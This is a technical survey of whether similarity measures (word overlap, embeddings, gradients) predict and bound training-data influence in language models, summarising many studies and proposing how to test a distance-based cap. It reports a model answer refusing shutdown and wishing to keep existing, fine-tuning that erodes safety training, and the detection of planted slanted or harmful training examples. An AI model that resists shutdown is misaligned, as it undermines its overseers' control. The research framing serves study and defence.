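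## Which kind of similarity predicts influence in language models

Word overlap is the easiest of these distances to compute. It partly predicts which training texts affect an answer in small language models, but it works less well in larger ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

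Retraining models of that size without one text would cost far too much. Grosse and colleagues instead estimated influence with a version of the Hessian formula, which corrects the overlap between two gradients for the curvature of the loss. Influence here is how much the log-probability of the answer would rise if the training data contained one more copy of the passage. An influence of 0.1 would make the answer about 1.1 times as likely. Larger values were rare in the biggest model.

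One answer in the study came from a chatbot that refused to be shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer, but few were related to its meaning. One was a history of the Anglican Church in colonial America that contained the word "existing". In the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme. They included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

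A test with translations showed the same trend. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the most influence on an English question and answer, then translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A cap on influence fitted to word overlap in a small model could therefore be too low for a large one.

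Influence was also very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Any cap on influence must be high enough to include these few passages, even if the rest have little influence.

Without the correction for curvature, the inner product of the gradients was a worse approximation of the effect the formula is meant to estimate, and the highest-scoring passages had no noticeable connection to the answer. Even the corrected scores are only estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such scores perform poorly in most settings, partly because changing a model's parameters does not always change its behaviour.

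### Facts in reverse order

Word order affected influence in models of every size. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and wrote training passages about it. Passages that gave the office first and the name second strongly influenced the model's prediction of the name, even when reworded. Passages that gave the name first had much less influence, and that influence came from the name alone, since deleting the office made no difference.

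Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, confirmed the effect by fine-tuning models. They made up celebrities and wrote 30 versions of each fact, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given a description, GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training texts had put the description first, and 0.0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

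The evidence for the same failure with real people is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

"A is B" and "B is A" contain the same words, so they are almost no distance apart by word overlap. Training on one doesn't change predictions on the other, which contradicts local elasticity but is consistent with an upper bound on influence. The bound becomes less useful, though. At that distance, it must be high enough to allow the large effect of rewordings that keep the original order, so it can't rule out an effect on the reversed question.

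Training on either order failed to help with the other, so both influences were close to zero and the result isn't an example of asymmetric influence. A symmetric distance could represent this by placing the two orders far apart, but word overlap can't.

How far apart a fact and its reversal should be depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next word. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better performance on reversed facts after also training on each text backwards, with names kept intact. A distance computed from the two sentences alone can't explain these differences.

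### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared all three kinds of similarity on one task. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 prompts about facts, such as which country a college is in. For each prompt, they used each method to choose ten sentences from 19.6 million in Wikipedia abstracts.

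The keyword method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. The embedding distance comes from Gecko, a text-embedding model. Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, uses the angle between gradients corrected for the optimiser and curvature.

They scored the choices in two ways. The first score depends on where the first sentence that states the fact appears on the list. It is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on, averaged over all prompts. The second score, one-step influence, is the rise in the probability of the correct answer after a single training step on a chosen sentence.

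| Sentences chosen by | Score for stating the fact | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.592 | 0.41 points |
| Embedding distance | 0.620 | 0.31 points |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.064 | 0.35 points |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.266 | 0.65 points |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 points |

TrackStar was better than keywords and embeddings at finding sentences that affect recall of a fact, but worse at finding sentences that state it. Even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points. The pattern was similar when the methods searched 365 million web passages. The passages TrackStar found raised the probability by 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for keywords and 0.54 for embeddings.

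Some of the influential passages were indirectly relevant. For a question about someone's native language, the top passage mentioned that the person was born in Amsterdam. For a question about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it was a note on a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the passages TrackStar selected contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the answer more probable in general, without teaching the model the fact.

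These results count against the idea that word overlap caps influence. Keyword search returns the sentences it scores as closest to the prompt, but the sentences TrackStar chose had more than twice the average effect. Some strong influences must therefore come from sentences outside keyword search's top ten. The gap between word overlap and influence may shrink as models improve, because the passages TrackStar found stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training.

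The cosine's advantage over the inner product is surprising because, according to the one-step formula, a longer gradient should mean a larger effect, so dividing by the lengths should make the prediction worse. Chang and colleagues think that the division removes noise. In the web search, the inner product tended to return long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Their training optimiser, Adafactor, may also have contributed, since it limits the size of each update.

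Embedding distance, which is meant to capture meaning, also reflects wording. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used mostly the same words to mean something else. At every depth of the models they tested, some sentences were closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. Models trained specifically to compare meanings almost always placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase when the distractor changed a name, but they often failed to do so when it changed a colour or who did what to whom.

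Rizwan and colleagues also studied model editing, which replaces a fact by changing a model's weights directly. The edits shifted predictions on other texts that shared words with the edited one. This agrees with the dependence on wording in Phi-3 and means that word overlap can predict some spillover, although gradients predict more.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

A developer who corrects one of a model's answers may also want to know which correct answers will become wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, fine-tuned models on one error at a time, usually for 30 steps. When retested on questions they had previously answered correctly, drawn from 36 earlier tasks, the models got between 1% and 10% wrong.

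Some of these had no obvious connection to the correction. After one model learned the right answer to a question about evaluation research, it no longer recognised that two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. Jin and Ren traced the mistake to the scores the model gives each possible next word. The correction lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research question, where neither word was a likely answer. About a tenth of this change carried over to the weight-loss question, lowering the scores there by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07, so the larger drop in its score flipped the answer. A cap on the change in scores would have to be very low to rule out such mistakes.

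Jin and Ren tested several ways to forecast which answers would change. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of its forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten examples it identified. A perfect score is 100.

| Forecast based on | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, last layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
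| How often earlier corrections broke the same answer | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Overlap of final-layer representations | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Learned similarity plus past frequency | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

The second row gives an unusually clear comparison of gradient similarity and embedding similarity. When only the last layer changes, the overlap of the representations is the tangent kernel, and it predicts forgetting better than past frequency does. The overlap does much worse when all the weights change, because it is then only an embedding similarity. However, in a FLAN-T5 model with 3 billion parameters, past frequency was the better predictor even when only the last layer changed.

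The learned similarity comes from a separate model trained on records of past forgetting. Without the frequencies of past forgetting, it carried over poorly to new kinds of tasks, scoring 34.9 for BART0, while the frequencies alone scored 46.2. A similarity learned from one set of corrections may therefore be unreliable for the next.

In later work, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned models on whole tasks and measured how much the loss rose on documents from their original training data. In OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, no measure of similarity between task and document was much use:

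| Similarity measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | −0.049 |
| Representations | 0.021 |
| Gradients of task and document | 0.061 |
| Document gradient and actual change in weights | −0.003 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the gradient view. If the change in weights were small enough, its inner product with a document's gradient would almost exactly equal the change in loss on that document. The lack of correlation suggests that full fine-tuning changes the weights too much for the one-step formula to apply. The original training had already reduced the loss on these documents, so curvature may account for much of the rise in loss during fine-tuning.

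Forgetting was still fairly predictable. Across 85 tasks and about 140,000 documents, the product of one number per task and one number per document explained more than half of the variance in forgetting. Under this model, the same documents are forgotten most whatever the task. The sum of three such products explained at least 69%. Much of the accuracy of Nadaf's forecasts likewise came from differences between prompts.

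Jin and Ren used this pattern to predict forgetting for new tasks. After fine-tuning on a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 documents and estimated it for the others from the records of earlier tasks. On unfamiliar types of task, their method's typical error for OLMo-1B was 2.82, compared with 3.53 for a method based on text embeddings. Their method requires some fine-tuning on the new task, so it can't give a bound in advance.

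### Safety training and later fine-tuning

Developers especially worry that a model will forget its safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether this forgetting depends on how similar the safety data is to the later fine-tuning data. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples that were either as similar as possible to the later data or as different as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine between the model's final-layer representations. They then fine-tuned each version and scored how harmful its answers were.

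| Later fine-tuning data | Harmfulness with similar safety data | Harmfulness with dissimilar safety data |
|---|---|---|
| About 52,000 ordinary instructions | 44.7% | 39.7% |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| 100 harmful questions and answers | 67.0% | 69.7% |

Before this fine-tuning, both versions scored about 7%. Dissimilar safety data reduced the damage slightly in the first two rows and increased it in the third. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed some safety examples into the later fine-tuning as a defence, the gap grew to 10 or 11 points on the two harmless datasets.

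The direction of most of these results fits the locality view, since fine-tuning seems to do more damage to safety training when the two sets of data are similar. But similarity has a small effect compared with the total damage. Even with dissimilar safety data, fine-tuning on 100 harmless requests for lists raised the harmfulness score by 65 points. All the safety examples came from the same collection of harmful questions, so "dissimilar" is relative.

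Another experiment by Hsiung and colleagues suggests that similarity among the fine-tuning examples also matters. Fine-tuning on 100 list requests from a single cluster raised the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 56.3%, while the 100 examples from the same dataset most similar to known harmful data raised it to only 40.7%. They attribute this to overfitting on a narrow set. Examples that resemble each other may also push the model in the same direction, so their small effects add up.

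### Problems at increasing distances

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a set of programming problems increasingly different from the training examples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 problems, either by fine-tuning on written solutions or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed the tests. For a fair comparison, they used versions from each method that solved about 70% of the training problems. The gains are in percentage points over the original model.

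| Test problem | Text similarity | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problem, in Python | Same text | 43 | 46 |
| Training problem, in C++ | 1.000 | 20 | 38 |
| Same task with a new story | 0.513 | 0 | 14 |
| Different problem of the same type | 0.373 | −6 | 8 |
| Recent problem chosen without matching | 0.346 | −2 | 12 |

The average gain from fine-tuning disappeared once the wording changed, even though the same program would still have solved the problem. Reinforcement learning helped at every distance, but its gain was no larger on problems of the same type than on unmatched ones, so part of it probably came from programming better in general. A bounding function fitted to one training method would therefore not suit the other.

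Text similarity also does not predict the first drop. The problem statement is identical for Python and C++, but asking for a solution in the other language more than halved the gain from fine-tuning. The model gained 35 points on the same task with a new story when its prompt included a worked solution to the original problem, without any training. As with reversed facts, the model could use information in its prompt that it did not carry over from fine-tuning.

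Zhang and colleagues trained on all 64 problems together, so the table doesn't isolate the influence of any one problem. Average gains can also hide large changes in opposite directions on individual problems.

### From one answer to a trait

All these measures compare a training example with a particular text, but a developer may care more about a general trait, such as flattery or malice, that shows up in many answers. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) adapted the Hessian formula to measure influence on such traits. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, then replace the gradient of the loss on one answer with the gradient of the activity along that direction.

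To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or bottom, and trained the model again. Another language model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

On all four datasets, rankings based on the trait worked better than those based on single answers. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only its most influential examples gave about 10. Most of the data had evidently diluted the effect of a harmful minority of examples.

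In one case, the model wrote a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary formula pointed to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the trait-based version pointed to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a much faster method, a form of embedding similarity that multiplies the model's activity on a training text by the trait direction and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It did well when the training data were close in subject to the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely for data containing mistakes in maths problems.

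On ordinary chatbot conversations, however, the low-compute method did best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked as safest gave the model an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for training on the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well.

### The best measure for each kind of influence

The angle between corrected gradients is clearly the best predictor of how one training step affects the recall of a fact. Keywords and embeddings are better only at finding texts that state the fact. When a developer corrects a single error by training all the weights, raw embedding similarity poorly predicts which other answers will break, and a similarity learned from past corrections predicts this best. None of the three measures predicts how fine-tuning on a whole task changes the loss on old documents, and records of past forgetting are more useful.

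When researchers remove groups of examples and retrain, gradients towards a trait usually predict influence best, though embeddings can match or beat them if the training and test data cover similar subjects. Embedding distance also predicted average refusals and average misalignment after fine-tuning, but those experiments did not compare it with gradient similarity.

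## Whether an average trend can become a guarantee

Most of the experiments on language models report averages, such as a refusal rate over thousands of prompts or a correlation across groups of questions, but the conjecture concerns the pair of inputs with the largest influence at each distance.

Suppose a developer measures influence for 1,000 pairs of inputs that are all equally far apart, and finds that it is 0.001 for 999 pairs and 0.5 for the other. Any valid φ must be at least 0.5 at that distance and, because φ decreases with distance, at every shorter distance too, even though the average influence of about 0.0015 looks like strong evidence of locality.

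If the developer tests a random 100 of the 1,000 pairs, there is only a 10% chance of including that pair. In a larger population, finding no violation in 3,000 random pairs gives 95% confidence that at most about one pair in 1,000 exceeds the cap. With 10,000 training examples and a million possible questions, there are 10 billion pairs, so about 10 million could still exceed the cap.

The gap between the average and the worst case can be large in real networks. In the CIFAR-10 estimates by Deng and colleagues, removing a picture of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much, on average, as the loss on cats. The largest influence between any two images was 153 times the largest average influence of a single image. When the layers below the last had random weights, the ratio was 43. These ratios don't refute the conjecture, because the extreme pairs may be near-duplicates,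 which any sensible distance would place close together. A cap depends on the largest influence between dissimilar images, which these ratios don't measure.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* comes closer to an exhaustive search, covering all 2.25 million ordered pairs among 1,500 question-and-answer records. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of the records. They then compared the loss on each record between models trained with and without each other record. For records without near-copies, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, which puts the second largest at about 0.15.

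Training 1,000 models is not enough to tell whether an influence of 0.15 is real. Including a record in training lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average. Because only half the models were trained on it, this variation alone gives a simple comparison of average losses a standard error of about 0.045. The largest of 1,499 random errors with that standard error would typically be about 0.15. The method also averages over many random training sets, so it could miss an influence that is large only when certain other records are present.

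In simple settings, researchers can prove a limit on the worst case. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical study of a method for estimating influence, considers a simplified model with n training points and true parameters β*. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, each training point's influence on a given test point is at most |β*|²/n times a polynomial in log n. The influence is much smaller if the test point is independent of the training data. The limit does not depend on the distance between the training point and the test point.

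### Estimates that do not match retraining

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that measuring the retraining influence of n examples requires training n + 1 models, even if training involves no randomness. Researchers therefore usually rely on estimates such as the Hessian formula. If the estimates are wrong, a search for the largest influence may find the wrong pairs.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the formula's estimates with the effect of removing one example and retraining. The correlation was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.03 for a small neural network. They traced the gap to five causes:

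- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes a change to a model that has already been trained.
- Practical versions of the formula add a term that keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. If it stopped earlier, retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.
- The formula treats the model's response as linear.
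- Computing the inverse of the Hessian exactly takes too much work, so researchers approximate it.

The first three causes accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula instead estimates how the model would change if the example counted for less while the parameters and the other predictions stayed close to their current values. For the same small network, the correlation with that quantity was 0.97. That quantity is arguably closer to what a developer who fine-tunes a model wants to know. The finding also limits what the CIFAR-10 ratios can show, because Deng and colleagues applied the formula to the last layer alone, and retraining the whole network could give quite different values.

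A further problem is that small changes grow during training. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, compare two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order. The only difference is that some examples count slightly more in one run, by an amount ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

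C · ε · S · (1 + exp(2A · S))

where C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change with the parameters.

In experiments with the language model BERT and an image classifier, the distance grew exponentially. For BERT, after a faster initial phase, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At a rate of 30, adding 0.1 to S multiplies the distance by 20. Influence estimates predicted changes in BERT's loss well for the first few steps, but their correlation with the actual changes then fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation was never as high and also declined.

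Multiplying this limit by A gives a cap on the change in loss at any input. But the cap is the same for every input and soon becomes too large to be useful. If the divergence continues for long enough, changing one example could alter predictions everywhere by as much as changing the random seed would. A cap on the difference between two particular runs would then have to be at least as large as the ordinary variation between runs, even for inputs far from the changed example.

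### Influence that varies between runs

One way around this is to compare many training runs that include the example with many that omit it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines distributional influence as the difference between the two resulting distributions of predictions, which can be measured as a change in mean, a change in variance, or a Wasserstein distance. To compute the paper's version of the Wasserstein distance, we match each run in one group with a run in the other so that the results differ as little as possible, then take the root mean square of the differences.

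These measures can differ on which examples matter. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples in MNIST whose removal had a similar effect. They also argue that a poor match between estimates and retraining may simply be due to noise from variation between runs. This noise could explain some of the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found, since they removed only 20 examples per model.

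Panda, Tarsadiva and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, show how averages can mislead, using two harmful examples whose removal raises a model's accuracy by the same amount on average. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. A developer who retrains once would probably do better to remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second. If accuracy did not otherwise vary, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 for the first removal and 0.32 for the second, so this measure does distinguish them.

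Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily someone who sees the result of training could tell whether the example was in the data. If the influence is μ, this is as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A guesser who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would correctly detect the example 6% of the time for μ = 0.1, 26% for μ = 1 and 91% for μ = 3. Panda and colleagues prove that k steps with an influence of μ each have a combined influence of at most μ · √k. For example, 10,000 steps with an influence of 0.01 each have a combined influence of at most 1.

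They tested a fast approximation by adding 50 answers slanted against a politician to the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Their method ranked more than 60% of these answers among the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44% for *LESS*, which averages gradient similarities. One subtly slanted answer scored 2.64 with their method and 0.04 with *LESS*, because it affected the tail of a distribution but hardly changed the average. However, the approximation samples from successive stages of training, so it measures variation between runs only if variation between stages is similar.

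A version of the conjecture for distributions would replace influence with one of these measures:

W(predictions at x' with x, predictions at x' without x) ≤ φ(d(x, x'))

If W is the Wasserstein distance and φ is 0.01 at the distance between x and x', adding x can't shift the average prediction at x' by more than 0.01. The prediction differs by 0.1 or more in at most 1% of the matched runs, whereas the original conjecture would rule out such a difference in every run. A developer with only one trained model can't tell whether it came from a run with a difference that large.

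Differential privacy already provides a constant bound of this kind. It is a property of training methods, usually achieved by adding noise, that limits how much any one example can change the distribution of trained models. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* points out that the same limit applies to every training example and every query. A bound based on distance is useful only if it is lower for distant inputs. For example, if μ is 1 for all pairs under the constant bound, a distance-based bound could reduce it to 0.1 for pairs beyond a certain distance.

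### Influence that changes during training

The sign changes that Lee and colleagues found in their experiment with animals and plants don't contradict the conjecture, because it limits only the size of the effect. The temporary peaks in influence are a bigger problem for the conjecture.

Lee and colleagues measure influence by taking many settings of the parameters near the current ones and calculating how the losses on two examples vary together. When the model is about to learn a new distinction, some of these settings already include it and others do not. If a share p of them do, the transition adds

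p · (1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

to the covariance of the two losses, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss on each example between the two groups of settings. When p is 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, which is 25 times its value when p is 0.01. The extra term depends on how much the transition changes the loss on each example. Two examples that look nothing alike can therefore affect each other strongly for a while if the model is learning something relevant to both.

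Retraining supported this account, because leaving an example out for a short period changed the loss most when that period coincided with the predicted peak.

Lee and colleagues also tracked influence in Pythia, a family of language models. Very early in training, symbols such as opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other, but the effect soon reversed. Influence between words that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to rise around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. These are averages over classes of words, so individual pairs could have higher peaks.

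A single metric can still give a valid bound throughout training, but the triangle inequality can make the bound very loose. Suppose the influence between A and B is 0.5 early in training and 0.01 later, the influence between B and C is 0.01 early and 0.5 later, and the influence between A and C is always 0.01. B is never strongly connected to both A and C at once, so with φ(d) = exp(−d), a separate metric for each stage can cap the influence between A and C at 0.01. Under a single metric, A and C must both be close to B, which limits how far apart they can be. The cap on the influence between them is then at least 0.25, which is 25 times the actual value.

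Using a new metric for each stage avoids this, but the developer has to know when a new stage has begun. One metric may be enough for a short fine-tuning run if the model does not learn any major new distinction.

### What a decisive test would need

Researchers would have to choose the metric and φ before measuring any influences, since some choice of the two always fits afterwards. They would also have to define influence beforehand. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a logistic regression model for clothing images that is simple enough for exact calculations. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a substantially different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for a class. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also led to different rankings. The effects of one training step were almost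 uncorrelated with the effects of slightly changing an example's weight and then fully re-optimising the model.

For fine-tuning, the most useful test would be to copy a trained model, train the copy on one example for a fixed number of steps, and measure how its predictions change. Training on one example at a time avoids the effects of other examples in the batch, which can change the result. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, for instance, scores examples by how far they move the parameters towards their final values, and an example's score falls when others in its batch push the parameters in the same direction. Researchers should repeat the test from several stages of training, with different random seeds, and on models they did not use to choose φ.

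They should then search for distant pairs with the largest influence. Gradient overlap can help them rank many pairs before they run any updates. Good candidates include training examples that the model gets badly wrong and test questions on which two answers are almost tied. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that the training points with the most influence on the parameters tend to lie near the boundary between classes.

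The search can also create new inputs. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, the researchers adjusted an image step by step to find the input whose predictions changed most when they removed a training image. With an approximation based on very wide networks, the largest change was at the removed image. For ordinary networks, it was at a slightly altered version of that image. A test of the conjecture would have to search only beyond a chosen distance from the removed image, because the conjecture concerns effects on distant inputs. The approximation took 40 minutes of GPU time to estimate effects that took 100 hours to measure by retraining.

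Some pairs will rank highest by chance, so the researchers would need to remeasure the top pairs with new seeds. Finding no violation does not prove that the cap holds, but it is stronger evidence if the search was thorough.

To be more useful than a constant cap, the cap also has to fall below the developer's tolerance at the distances between real questions. Another useful comparison is a cap that depends only on the training example, for instance on the probability the model assigns to it. If that cap is just as tight, taking distance into account doesn't improve the guarantee.

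The strongest support for the view that influence is local in input space would be a limit on influence, based on word overlap or a separate embedding model, that still held when tested on new models. The search for pairs that exceed this limit should use gradients, because gradients can reveal strong connections between texts that look unrelated.

If influence is local only in gradient space, this search should find pairs that exceed the input-based cap, and the two gradients in each of those pairs should overlap strongly. A cap based on gradients measured beforehand should also hold after many steps on the same example. If it held after one small step of plain gradient descent, that would be only weak evidence, because in that case the cap follows from the one-step formula.

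The sceptics would be right if the search kept finding distant pairs with nearly the maximum influence under every distance measure tried, or if φ had to change substantially for each new model. If violations were very rare, developers could still use distance to forecast the effect on ordinary questions, but it would protect much less against an attacker, who could also search for the rare pairs.
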